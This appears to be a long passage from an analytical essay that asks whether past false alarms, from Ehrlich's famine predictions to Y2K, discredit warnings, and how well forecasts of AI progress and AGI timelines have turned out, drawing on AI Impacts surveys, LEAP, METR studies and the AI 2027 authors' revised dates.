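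Luu found that the better forecasters mostly knew their subject in depth. His favourite examples are Bill Gates and other Microsoft executives of the 1990s, who saw that the web browser would become a more important platform than any operating system. They had detailed technical knowledge and constantly received information from inside the industry. This fits Yudkowsky's observation that three months before the first nuclear reactor ran, Fermi no longer thought a reactor was impossible, while people outside the project probably still thought one was fifty years away. A reassurance from someone who can see the latest work should therefore count for more than one from a famous scientist in a neighbouring field.

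A reassurance from a well-informed person shouldn't count as proof. Steve Ballmer, who ran Microsoft after Bill Gates and had access to information as good as Gates's, said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would get any significant market share.

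## Do past false alarms discredit warnings?

Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who studied butterflies, probably made the most famous failed warning of the twentieth century. The Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich 1932-2026* (2026), a hostile obituary, quotes a 1967 article in which he wrote that vast famines would come between 1970 and 1985 and that "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death." The next year he expanded the article into a bestselling book, *The Population Bomb*. Ehrlich is a strong example for anyone who wants to dismiss warnings about AI, because he was an eminent scientist who gave dates and was badly wrong.

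Luu collects some of Ehrlich's other predictions in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*. Ehrlich wrote that India couldn't possibly feed 200 million more people by 1980. In 1970 he said that all important animal life in the sea would be extinct in ten years. In 1971 he expected that by 2000 the United Kingdom would be a group of impoverished islands with 70 million hungry inhabitants, and said he would take even money that England would no longer exist.

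Famines killed millions of people after 1968, but *The Real Population Bomb*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that campaigns against regulation, points out that none of them happened because world food production had fallen behind population. Food production per person grew by 26.5% over 40 years. India's population doubled, yet the average Indian ate more, largely because the Green Revolution brought high-yielding wheat and rice to poor countries.

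Ehrlich can't easily claim that people averted the famines he predicted, because he had written that "nothing can prevent a substantial increase in the world death rate", and the death rate fell. Fear of famine drove some of the plant breeders and officials behind the Green Revolution, so the danger may still have been partly real. But his advice would have made things worse. He endorsed a plan to end food aid to "hopeless" countries, including India and Egypt, both of which later fed far larger populations without relying on aid.

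Ehrlich's warning also did harm. Dorling (2026), in *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary*, writes that his emphasis on population growth influenced oppressive policies. After a scientific journal published a tribute calling Ehrlich a visionary, Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, replied that his vision included sending American helicopters and surgical instruments to help with forced sterilization in India.

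### The bet with Julian Simon

The economist Julian Simon thought that more people would mean more ideas for getting round shortages. In 1980 he offered to bet that raw materials would become cheaper. Paul Ehrlich and two colleagues accepted and bought, on paper, $200 worth each of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. Simon would pay them any rise in the total price by 1990, adjusted for inflation, and they would pay him any fall. World population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, but all five metals became cheaper after inflation, and Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

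Ehrlich's lost bet with Simon on metal prices is weaker evidence against his warnings than its fame suggests. Metal prices swing a lot from decade to decade, and the economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski later found that Ehrlich would have won over most ten-year periods since 1900. Metal prices also have little to do with famine. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a second bet, on 15 environmental trends such as global temperature. Simon refused because he wanted to bet on measures of human welfare. The main evidence against Ehrlich is still that the famines he predicted didn't happen.

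Ehrlich admitted he would have lost a bet on England, but added that the country was having "all kinds of problems, just like everybody else." The journalist Dan Gardner complained that Ehrlich took credit for foreseeing AIDS and global warming while saying little about his failures. Ehrlich had predicted that overcrowding and hunger would spread disease, which isn't how AIDS arose, and warming was only one of many scenarios he described. In 2015 he said, "My language would be even more apocalyptic today," rather than arguing, as Luu had expected, that his warnings had helped to avert the crisis.

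Ehrlich's failed predictions are a good reason to ignore a further warning from him. He kept predicting disaster through five decades of rising food production, so it seems he would have warned whether or not disaster was near. His warnings are therefore little evidence of disaster, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. His record is much weaker evidence about other people's warnings, because critics choose him as an example for being so wrong. Still, other warnings are worth checking for his mistake, which was to extend one trend and assume that farmers and governments wouldn't respond in time. Anyone who predicts an AI catastrophe on the assumption that companies and governments will do nothing as problems mount needs to defend that assumption.

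### Four things that can happen after a warning

Overpopulation usually appears in a list of predicted catastrophes. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) puts it beside nuclear war, pollution, global warming and AI, and jokes that the demand for technological apocalypses far exceeds the supply, but grants that each prediction needs its own evaluation. Lists like this fail to distinguish four possible outcomes: the danger was never real, people averted it, the harm came but seemed worth it, or the harm came as warned. A warning is a false alarm only if the danger was never real.

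A warning can be reasonable even if it turns out to be a false alarm. Saccharin is a well-documented example. Experiments showed that the sweetener gave rats bladder cancer, and from 1977 the United States required a warning label. Scientists later found that the way it causes cancer in rats appears to be irrelevant to humans. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, argue that the label was still justified at the time because nobody could have known this.

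Ozone depletion is the clearest case of averted harm. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, then used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In 1987 governments signed a treaty to cut the gases, and the layer is slowly recovering. Because the worst never happened, the warning can look foolish to someone who forgets the treaty. A 1994 book listed ozone among exaggerated environmental fears.

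In weaving, the harm happened, and most people now think the change was worth it. Britain had over 200,000 handloom weavers in the 1820s and only a few thousand by the 1860s, after power looms had driven down their pay and taken most of their work. Cheap cloth has benefited almost everyone since, but most of those who judge the change worthwhile did not lose their living to it.

Leaded petrol did the harm that people had warned of. Herbert Needleman and David Gee cover the case in a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*. In 1925 the physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that lead poisoning would develop so slowly that almost every car would be using the fuel before the public noticed. The following year, a government committee found no good grounds for a ban. The United States began to phase out the fuel only in the 1970s, after it had damaged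 children's brains for decades. Someone classifying warnings in 1930 would probably have called Henderson's a false alarm.

The year 2000 bug is harder to classify. Before 2000, many programs stored years as two digits, and engineers warned that computers would fail when 99 became 00. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. Sceptics point out that countries such as Italy spent little and also had few problems. Defenders of the repairs reply that those countries relied less on old systems and benefited from fixes to software that everyone used. Both are probably partly right. The bug caused real errors, including one in Sheffield that led a hospital computer to give more than 150 pregnant women the wrong risk of Down's syndrome, but some of the spending may have been unnecessary.

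Some warnings don't yet have an outcome. Nuclear war could still happen, so a warning about it has failed only if it included a date that has passed. In the 1980s people began to fear "grey goo", tiny machines that would copy themselves until they had consumed everything. Nobody has built such machines, so anyone who expected them soon was wrong, but warnings about what they would do *if* built remain untested. Many warnings about superintelligence are conditional in the same way.

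### How many alleged false alarms were false?

Hansen and Tickner made the most systematic attempt to sort such cases. The European Environment Agency's first volume of *Late lessons*, published in 2001, covered only warnings that people had ignored. Its editors invited industry to suggest cases of needless precaution, but received no suitable ones. For the second volume, in 2013, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature for phrases such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed experts, and collected 88 alleged false alarms, most of them from a handful of books by critics of regulation.

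They accepted a case only if a government had acted on the warning and scientists had later reached at least "high confidence" (67% to 95%) that the suspected danger wasn't there. They relied on reviews by bodies such as the World Health Organization where these existed, otherwise on national reviews, and failing that on the research literature. The numbers below come from adding up their list.

| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
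|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Ozone depletion |
| Evidence uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No government acted on the warning | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing the risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

A precaution can make a warning look false, as happened with nitrites, which are added to bacon to prevent botulism. Scientists found in the 1970s that nitrites can form cancer-causing chemicals in the body. American regulators kept nitrites legal but required bacon producers to use less and to add a form of vitamin C that blocks the reaction. Within a year, nearly all bacon had no detectable amount of the chemicals. Two critics later described the episode as one of the greatest unfounded health scares of recent times.

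Besides saccharin, the false alarms were swine flu, food irradiation and a disease of American corn. Swine flu did the most damage. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a virus resembling the 1918 flu, and one died. Experts had never seen a new strain of flu appear without causing a major epidemic, and they unanimously advised President Ford to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended the programme over reports of 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The epidemic never came. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until the danger was clearer, which would have kept most of the protection and avoided most of the harm.

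The count of only four false alarms in 88 cases, which seems to badly undermine complaints about false alarms, depends heavily on how a false alarm is defined. The warning that the MMR vaccine causes autism was a false alarm, since doctors have found no link, even though no government acted on it. If the 32 disputed cases are left out and all 11 unregulated ones count as false, the share rises from 5% to 27%. If every disputed case also proved false, it would be 53%. Counting all 11 as false overstates the share, since they include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women.

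Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticises the journal article behind the agency's chapter, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). He argues that it called risks "real" when nobody had shown any harm, for example by treating deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and ambiguous correlations as proof of cause. Even a risk that didn't exist could pass such a test. He has a point, because the 28 risks it called real include monosodium glutamate, a flavouring that food regulators generally consider safe.

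The Scientific Alliance, a British group critical of environmental campaigners, objected in an article on Cambridge Network to counting a campaign's fears as a false alarm only once a government had acted on them. It also mocked the decision to treat genetically modified crops and mobile phones as unresolved. It wrongly reported that the MMR vaccine was on the unresolved list too, but its main objection is sound, because parents who refuse a vaccine can harm their children even when no government acts. The case for calling mobile phones a false alarm has also become stronger since 2013, as a 2024 review commissioned by the World Health Organization found no link with brain cancer.

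A yes-or-no verdict also leaves out how bad the harm was. Hansen and Tickner count acid rain as a real risk because an American government programme found damage to certain sensitive mountain forests, though it also found that most forests were not known to be affected. Someone who had warned that forests were dying everywhere would still get credit for identifying a real risk. Similarly, someone who predicts that AI will kill everyone might claim to be right if AI causes a few serious accidents.

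Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with ignored dangers. Their study can't show this, because they started from warnings that somebody had already called false, and the agency chose the ignored dangers in its first volume as lessons. Neither collection is a sample of all warnings. The study does show that critics' lists of false alarms are unreliable, because even on Cox's view many entries are uncertain rather than false.

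### A fairer sample

The sociologist Allan Mazur studied 31 health warnings made between 1948 and 1971, which he took from Edward Lawless's 1977 book on public controversies about technology. Lawless had chosen the cases before their outcomes were clear. According to the publisher's summary of Mazur's book, the warnings covered subjects such as DDT, fluoridation, nuclear weapons testing and the contraceptive pill. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book, reports that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not.

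Of the 31 warnings in Mazur's study, 13 (42%) were false alarms, a far higher share than Hansen and Tickner's 5%. The review of Mazur counts a 1959 scare over weedkiller on cranberries as a false alarm, while Hansen and Tickner call it unresolved. Still, Mazur's figures don't support dismissing warnings, because anyone who ignored all 31 would have ignored 18 real dangers.

Mazur also looked for signs that could have separated the true warnings from the false ones at the time. Warnings were more often true when they came from ordinary research at a recognized scientific institution than when they came from officials or campaigners, and when they appeared in isolation rather than amid other health scares. The amount of hype made no difference. Rachel Carson's warnings about pesticides in *Silent Spring* were an exception, since she was writing as a journalist to a public already worried by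 other scares. These patterns are at most suggestive because they come from only 31 cases.

Mazur's clues give mixed results for AI. Some warnings come from published experiments at established institutions, while others come from campaigners or from interviews in which researchers go well beyond their results. All of Mazur's cases were about health, so the clues may not apply to AI.

### "The Doomers Were Right"

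In an October 2025 essay, *The Doomers Were Right*, algon33 argues that people who mock old warnings usually haven't checked what happened. Besides citing the textile workers and the lost habit of memorizing, algon33 claims that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works, and that divorce rates soared after divorce became easier, as opponents had predicted. algon33 adds that those who gave the warnings might not agree that the changes were worth it, because they had different values. They might feel that a world where people seldom sing together or recite poetry proved them right.

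The essay is a useful corrective, but several of its examples are weak. algon33 gives no evidence for the claim about reading. The essay also counts the panic over Dungeons & Dragons, a fantasy game that parents feared was linked to devil worship, as partly correct because devils are now acceptable heroes in fiction. Few of those parents would have campaigned over that change alone. algon33 concedes that the warnings were often vague and exaggerated. For example, people said coffee shops would destroy society when they should have said that rebels would meet there.

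A more basic objection is that algon33, too, has picked cases from a great many predictions of doom. *Historical predictions that technology would bring calamity have largely failed*, by the economic historians Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth, reaches the conclusion in its title. That conclusion is compatible with algon33's claim, because a technology can do the damage people feared without causing a calamity, but it does mean that old warnings were better evidence of some harm than of disaster.

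People who worry about AI have called for a dataset of past technology panics that records whether the people building the technology shared the fear, and whether the arguments could have survived scrutiny at the time. Both would help in assessing warnings about AI, since many of its builders are among those giving them, unlike in the panic over bicycles. No such dataset seems to exist yet. The Pessimists Archive collects clippings without scoring them, and the lists by Mazur and by Hansen and Tickner are mostly about health and the environment.

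### Nobody survives to record a correct extinction warning

If a warning of human extinction had ever come true, nobody would be here to record it. Even a perfect dataset would therefore contain only failed extinction warnings, however dangerous the past really was.

Suppose humanity has faced twenty independent risks, each with a 10% chance of killing everyone. The chance of surviving all twenty is 0.9^20, or about 12%. Historians in any surviving world would find twenty warnings and no extinctions, exactly as they would if the risks had been imaginary.

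*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) gives a simple model of this effect for natural disasters such as asteroid impacts. Let P be the probability of a catastrophe and Q the probability that humans still come to exist if it happens. The share of inhabited planets with a catastrophe in their past is PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ). If P is 50% and Q is 10%, then out of 1,000 planets, the 500 that escape the catastrophe end up with people, and so do 50 of the 500 that suffer it. People would find a catastrophe in the past of 50 of the 550 inhabited planets, or 9%, and might conclude that the risk was 9% when it was 50%. *Anthropic shadow*, which Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom wrote with Milan Ćirković, argues that for this reason, estimates based on past frequencies understate the risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars.

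This effect doesn't distort all evidence. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Max Tegmark and Bostrom used the age of the Earth to assess how common planet-destroying disasters are. If they were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before many disasters had struck. The Earth formed fairly late, which suggests that such disasters are rare.

Survival is still some evidence of safety, because people are more likely to survive if the risks are small. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, rejects the claim that people's inability to observe their own extinction biases risk estimates from the historical record. The philosopher John Leslie's story of a firing squad helps explain why someone might agree. A prisoner who survives a volley from many marksmen should suspect that they meant to miss, even though he could never have observed his own death.

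The same reasoning applies to the twenty risks. If we add 1,000 worlds in which the risks were all imaginary to the 1,000 in which each was 10%, all the safe worlds survive, along with 122 of the dangerous ones, so 89% of the surviving worlds are safe. Someone who first thought the two kinds of world equally likely, and so expected a 5% risk from the next threat of this kind, should now expect about 1%. This calculation assumes that people are equally likely to be in any surviving world, which philosophers dispute, especially for disasters that predate humans. The assumption is more natural for nuclear war, because many people who were alive when the risk began are still alive.

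How reassuring this is depends on how many serious extinction risks there have been. If there were only three, surviving them would reduce the estimate from 5% to just 4.2%. Nobody who knew much about bicycles or elevators thought they had a 10% chance of killing everyone, so for risks from technology, three seems closer to the truth than twenty. The lower estimate also applies to AI only if AI resembles the earlier threats. Survival is much stronger evidence against confident predictions of extinction. If people had given each of twenty independent risks a 50% chance of ending humanity, the chance of surviving them all would have been about one in a million.

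The selection effect can't explain away Ehrlich's failed predictions, because the famines he predicted would have left billions of people alive to confirm them. It also doesn't hide most near misses. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a malfunction. Historians can count incidents like this one, although they disagree about how close any of them came to war.

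## How have forecasts of AI progress turned out?

Each side of the debate over when advanced AI will arrive cites failed forecasts from the period that supports its view. Those who think it is far off cite the 1950s and 1960s, when leading researchers wrongly predicted that machines would soon match people. Those who think it is close cite the 2020s, in which AI has repeatedly passed tests years before forecasters expected it to.

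### The early optimists

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new mathematical theorem. No computer beat the world champion in a match until 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, wrote in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. *Life* magazine quoted him in 1970 as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying it.

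In a 2016 report for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser examined how typical these forecasts were. He found that excitement about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people often exaggerate how extreme it was. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as something that might arrive in the next few decades. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial programs for narrow tasks.

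A poll from the time also suggests that Simon and Minsky were unusually optimistic. In 1972 the British researcher Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists when machines would reach adult human intelligence. Their answers split roughly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years. Those who said 20 years were clearly wrong, but those who said more than 50 may turn out to be right.

People still cite a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala as proof that AI researchers have no special insight into when AI will arrive, but the paper's comparison of experts with non-experts was mistaken. Armstrong and Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and concluded that experts' predictions looked just like non-experts'. Katja Grace, who runs the surveys at the research group AI Impacts, found that they had misread a column of their spreadsheet as recording who was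 an expert, and they agreed with her.

Armstrong and Sotala also found that more than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction, which fits the old joke that it is always 20 years away. But it can be reasonable to keep making the same forecast. Suppose someone thinks AI has the same chance of arriving each year, and a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years. As long as it hasn't arrived and they have learned nothing else, they should go on saying "20 years". If their estimate is right, there is still a one in eight chance that AI won't arrive for 60 years, so the long wait is only fairly weak evidence that the estimate was too optimistic.

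### What AI researchers expected

AI Impacts asks researchers who have published at leading AI conferences when "high-level machine intelligence" will exist. The term means machines that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists four editions of the survey, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The table shows how the predicted date changed over the first three.

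| Survey | Researchers who took part | Year by which they gave a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |

The date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years between 2022 and 2023. The questions were nearly identical, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so a change of wording can't explain the larger shift. Many of the researchers were different, but OpenAI's release of ChatGPT between the two surveys is a likelier explanation. If so, progress in their own field had badly surprised the researchers surveyed in 2022.

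Answers within a single survey can depend heavily on how the question is worded. AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people ("high-level machine intelligence"), and others when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply ("full automation of labor"). *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports a date of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation. Researchers had also given much later dates for full automation in earlier surveys. The gap is hard to explain, because occupations are made up of tasks, so a machine that did every task better could do every occupation. Both questions asked what would be feasible, so reluctance to hire machines shouldn't explain the gap.

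People can quote 2047 to show that experts think AI is close, or 2116 to show the opposite, but the researchers don't seem to have had a settled view that matches either date. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that answers about harm also depended on how the survey asked, with between 38% and 51% of researchers giving at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction.

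Calculating an overall forecast from the survey answers adds further uncertainty. Each researcher gave three pairs of years and probabilities, such as a 10% chance by 2035. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that AI Impacts had to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps involve judgement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, also warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about AI. Grace and colleagues checked for response bias and found that most groups responded at similar rates.

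The surveys also ask about smaller milestones, and some have already been reached. In 2016 researchers expected AI to write high-school essays by 2026, and ChatGPT was writing them in 2022. In 2023 they gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI would be able to fine-tune a language model, which means training it further for a particular purpose. By the end of 2025, an AI model had scored above the human baseline on a set of machine-learning problems that included fine-tuning a language model.

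The largest error is in the newest edition, from December 2024, which more than 1,000 researchers answered. Their median date for AI solving an important unsolved mathematics problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd (2026) writes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds, it came about 28 years before the median date and less than two years after the survey. Todd adds that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

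These examples may overstate how consistently researchers underestimated the pace of AI progress. In 2026, a milestone that researchers expected in 2054 can already have arrived early, but it can't yet be late. A tally of the long-range milestones that have resolved so far will therefore show mostly early arrivals, even if the forecasts overall expected milestones too soon. A fairer test would take every milestone in a survey and compare the number that the forecasts implied would arrive by now with the number that did. Forecasts for a fixed date one or two years ahead also avoid the problem, because they resolve on that date whether progress is fast or slow.

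### Forecasts that were too slow

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, organised a contest of this kind in 2021. Professional forecasters predicted how well AI would do on four *benchmarks*, or standard tests, in June 2022 and later years. These were the results after the first year.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics for school pupils) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
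| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in short videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Classifying images that someone has altered to fool the AI | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The best system had scored about 7% on MATH when the contest began. The forecasters didn't expect AI to reach 50% until 2025, but it did so about three years earlier. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who later helped write the scenario *AI 2027*, admitted that he and the crowd had "badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU". He then moved his median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) from 2060 to 2050.

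Progress on the altered images was slower than the forecasters in Steinhardt's contest had expected. This test measures whether an AI keeps working when someone is trying to break it, which matters for safety. The contest is therefore no reason to assume that forecasts of safety research are also too cautious. It covered only four benchmarks, so it isn't strong evidence that those forecasts are too optimistic either.

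The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, started a larger project in June 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). LEAP repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public about the future of AI. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the panel, compared its forecasts and some others with what happened. The table combines his figures with the institute's.

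| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Experts: 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Experts: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026; superforecasters: 3.5 hours | About 3 hours by April 2026 |
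| Share of work tasks done with help from AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The programming forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which cautions that the test's problems change, so later scores could be lower. Todd reports an even higher score, 53% by the end of 2025. By either figure, AI reached the level experts expected for 2030 about five years early.

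The forecasters in the third row were partly working from old information. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* says that the survey opened on 20 April 2026, when the longest measured task was 1.5 hours. METR, an independent organisation that measures what AI systems can do, added a much stronger model from Anthropic on 8 May, towards the end of the survey. An eight-month forecast that started from the 1.5-hour figure could therefore be out of date within three weeks.

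Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters also gave low odds to AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did.

LEAP's experts at least recognized how uncertain they were about mathematics. Their median estimate was a 60% chance that AI would solve or help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. But a quarter of them gave 81% or more and another quarter gave 30% or less, so anyone deferring to the experts would have had to choose which ones to believe.

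Some forecasters have underestimated AI progress even while trying to correct for that error. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster, predicted that by the end of the year AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. The record was then about five hours. The long-run trend pointed to a little under 20, and she deliberately forecast above it. Within weeks, METR estimated that a new model had reached about 12 hours. Ten months before her forecasts were due to resolve, Cotra called them much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026). She also noted that METR's estimate was very rough, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

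One group did forecast benchmarks well. About 421 people, recruited mostly through social media and a newsletter, predicted at the start of 2025 how AI would perform by the end of the year. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual result was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* Their forecasts were nearly exact on machine-learning problems, 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity test, and 7 points too high on a programming test. Three-quarters of the group thought there was more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something as bad as extinction.

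A group of mostly junior people who were worried about AI predicted FrontierMath scores better than the LEAP panel did later the same year, when most of the panel expected less than 32% even by the end of 2026. This is good evidence against the assumption that people who fear AI must exaggerate what it can do. But it is little evidence about whether their fears are right. Those in the group who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. Some also had the benefit of an OpenAI result, announced while the survey was open, that raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%.

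### Forecasts that were too fast

Over the same years, other forecasts overestimated AI progress. The most famous is Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years. He allowed that it might take ten, but still advised hospitals to stop training new radiologists. Following this advice would have worsened the shortage of radiologists, because demand for them kept rising.

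Driverless cars were late too. In 2016 Ford promised a fully autonomous car for ride services by 2021. In 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless ride service to the public in October 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area. By the spring of 2025 it was giving about 250,000 paid rides a week in a few American cities. Engineers were right that a car could drive itself, but the companies badly underestimated how long it would take to make the cars safe enough for many different streets.

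In early 2025, METR tested forecasts of how much AI would speed up experienced programmers. Sixteen programmers worked on 246 tasks from software projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Economists expected a cut of 39%, and machine-learning experts 38%. Instead, the programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. After finishing, they still believed AI had made them 20% faster.

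The result quickly went out of date. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that METR's follow-up in February 2026 found that AI made programmers between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast. METR thought even this estimate was too low, because programmers who expected AI to help a lot were less willing to take part in a study that would sometimes forbid it. Anyone who in 2026 cited the first trial as proof that AI doesn't help programmers made the same mistake as the experts in 2025, who assumed that impressive models must already be useful.

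The trial is still a good reason to distrust what people say about their own productivity. In April 2026, Anthropic's employees reported that AI made them about four times as productive on average. Their estimate may be closer to the truth than the programmers' estimates in 2025, because the models had improved so much. But the programmers couldn't tell a slowdown from a speed-up, so the employees may not be able to tell whether AI doubled their productivity or quadrupled it.

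Widely publicised forecasts seem to predict progress too early more often than most forecasts do. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks the "loudest" public predictions, had settled five by September 2026 and listed only one as correct, the prediction about the mathematics olympiad. The four misses included Hinton's forecast and Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five predictions chosen because they were loud can't show how often AI forecasts fail. Todd looked at more forecasts and thinks that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. He estimates that what they promised in six months usually took six to 18 months.

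Whether forecasters overestimated or underestimated AI has depended at least as much on what they were forecasting as on when they made the forecast. In 2016, Hinton expected too much of AI in hospitals, while respondents to the AI Impacts survey expected too little of its writing. In early 2025, experts overestimated how much AI would help programmers, at about the time that most forecasters were underestimating how well it would do mathematics.

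### How the authors of AI 2027 changed their dates

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and superintelligence soon follows. Many readers took it as a prediction for 2027. The group had said that 2027 was the most likely year, but each author's median, the date by which they gave it a 50% chance of happening, was later. The most likely year and the median can differ a lot when the date might be soon but could also be decades away. Scott Alexander, a co-author, described the scenario in *Introducing AI 2027* as roughly the 80th percentile for speed, so he thought progress would probably be slower.

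AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for AGI over time, where AGI means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. The oldest entries are rough reconstructions. The last row applies the change of about a year and a half that the group announced in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

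| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | Unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

When the group moved its forecasts later during 2025, newspapers reported that it had pushed back its predicted date for the end of humanity. The group complained that several articles had exaggerated the change by comparing its old most likely year with its new median. Kokotajlo's median had actually moved by about two and a half years since the scenario appeared.

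In April 2026 the group reversed direction and brought its dates forward, because AI had been improving at programming faster than it expected. In November it brought them forward much further. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. As recently as August, Kokotajlo had expected this sooner than anyone else in the group, and even he had given it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The update also gives chances between 35% and 65% that AGI, as the group defines it, will arrive before 2028. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that the forecasting group Sentinel also brought its date for superhuman AI forward, from 2031 to about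 2028.

The main reason for the November change was a METR report on Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff, according to a Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). METR estimated that, on a score that combines many tests, Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. It guessed that by October 2026 about 80% of the extra speed came from AI itself. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. In August, even the fastest version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

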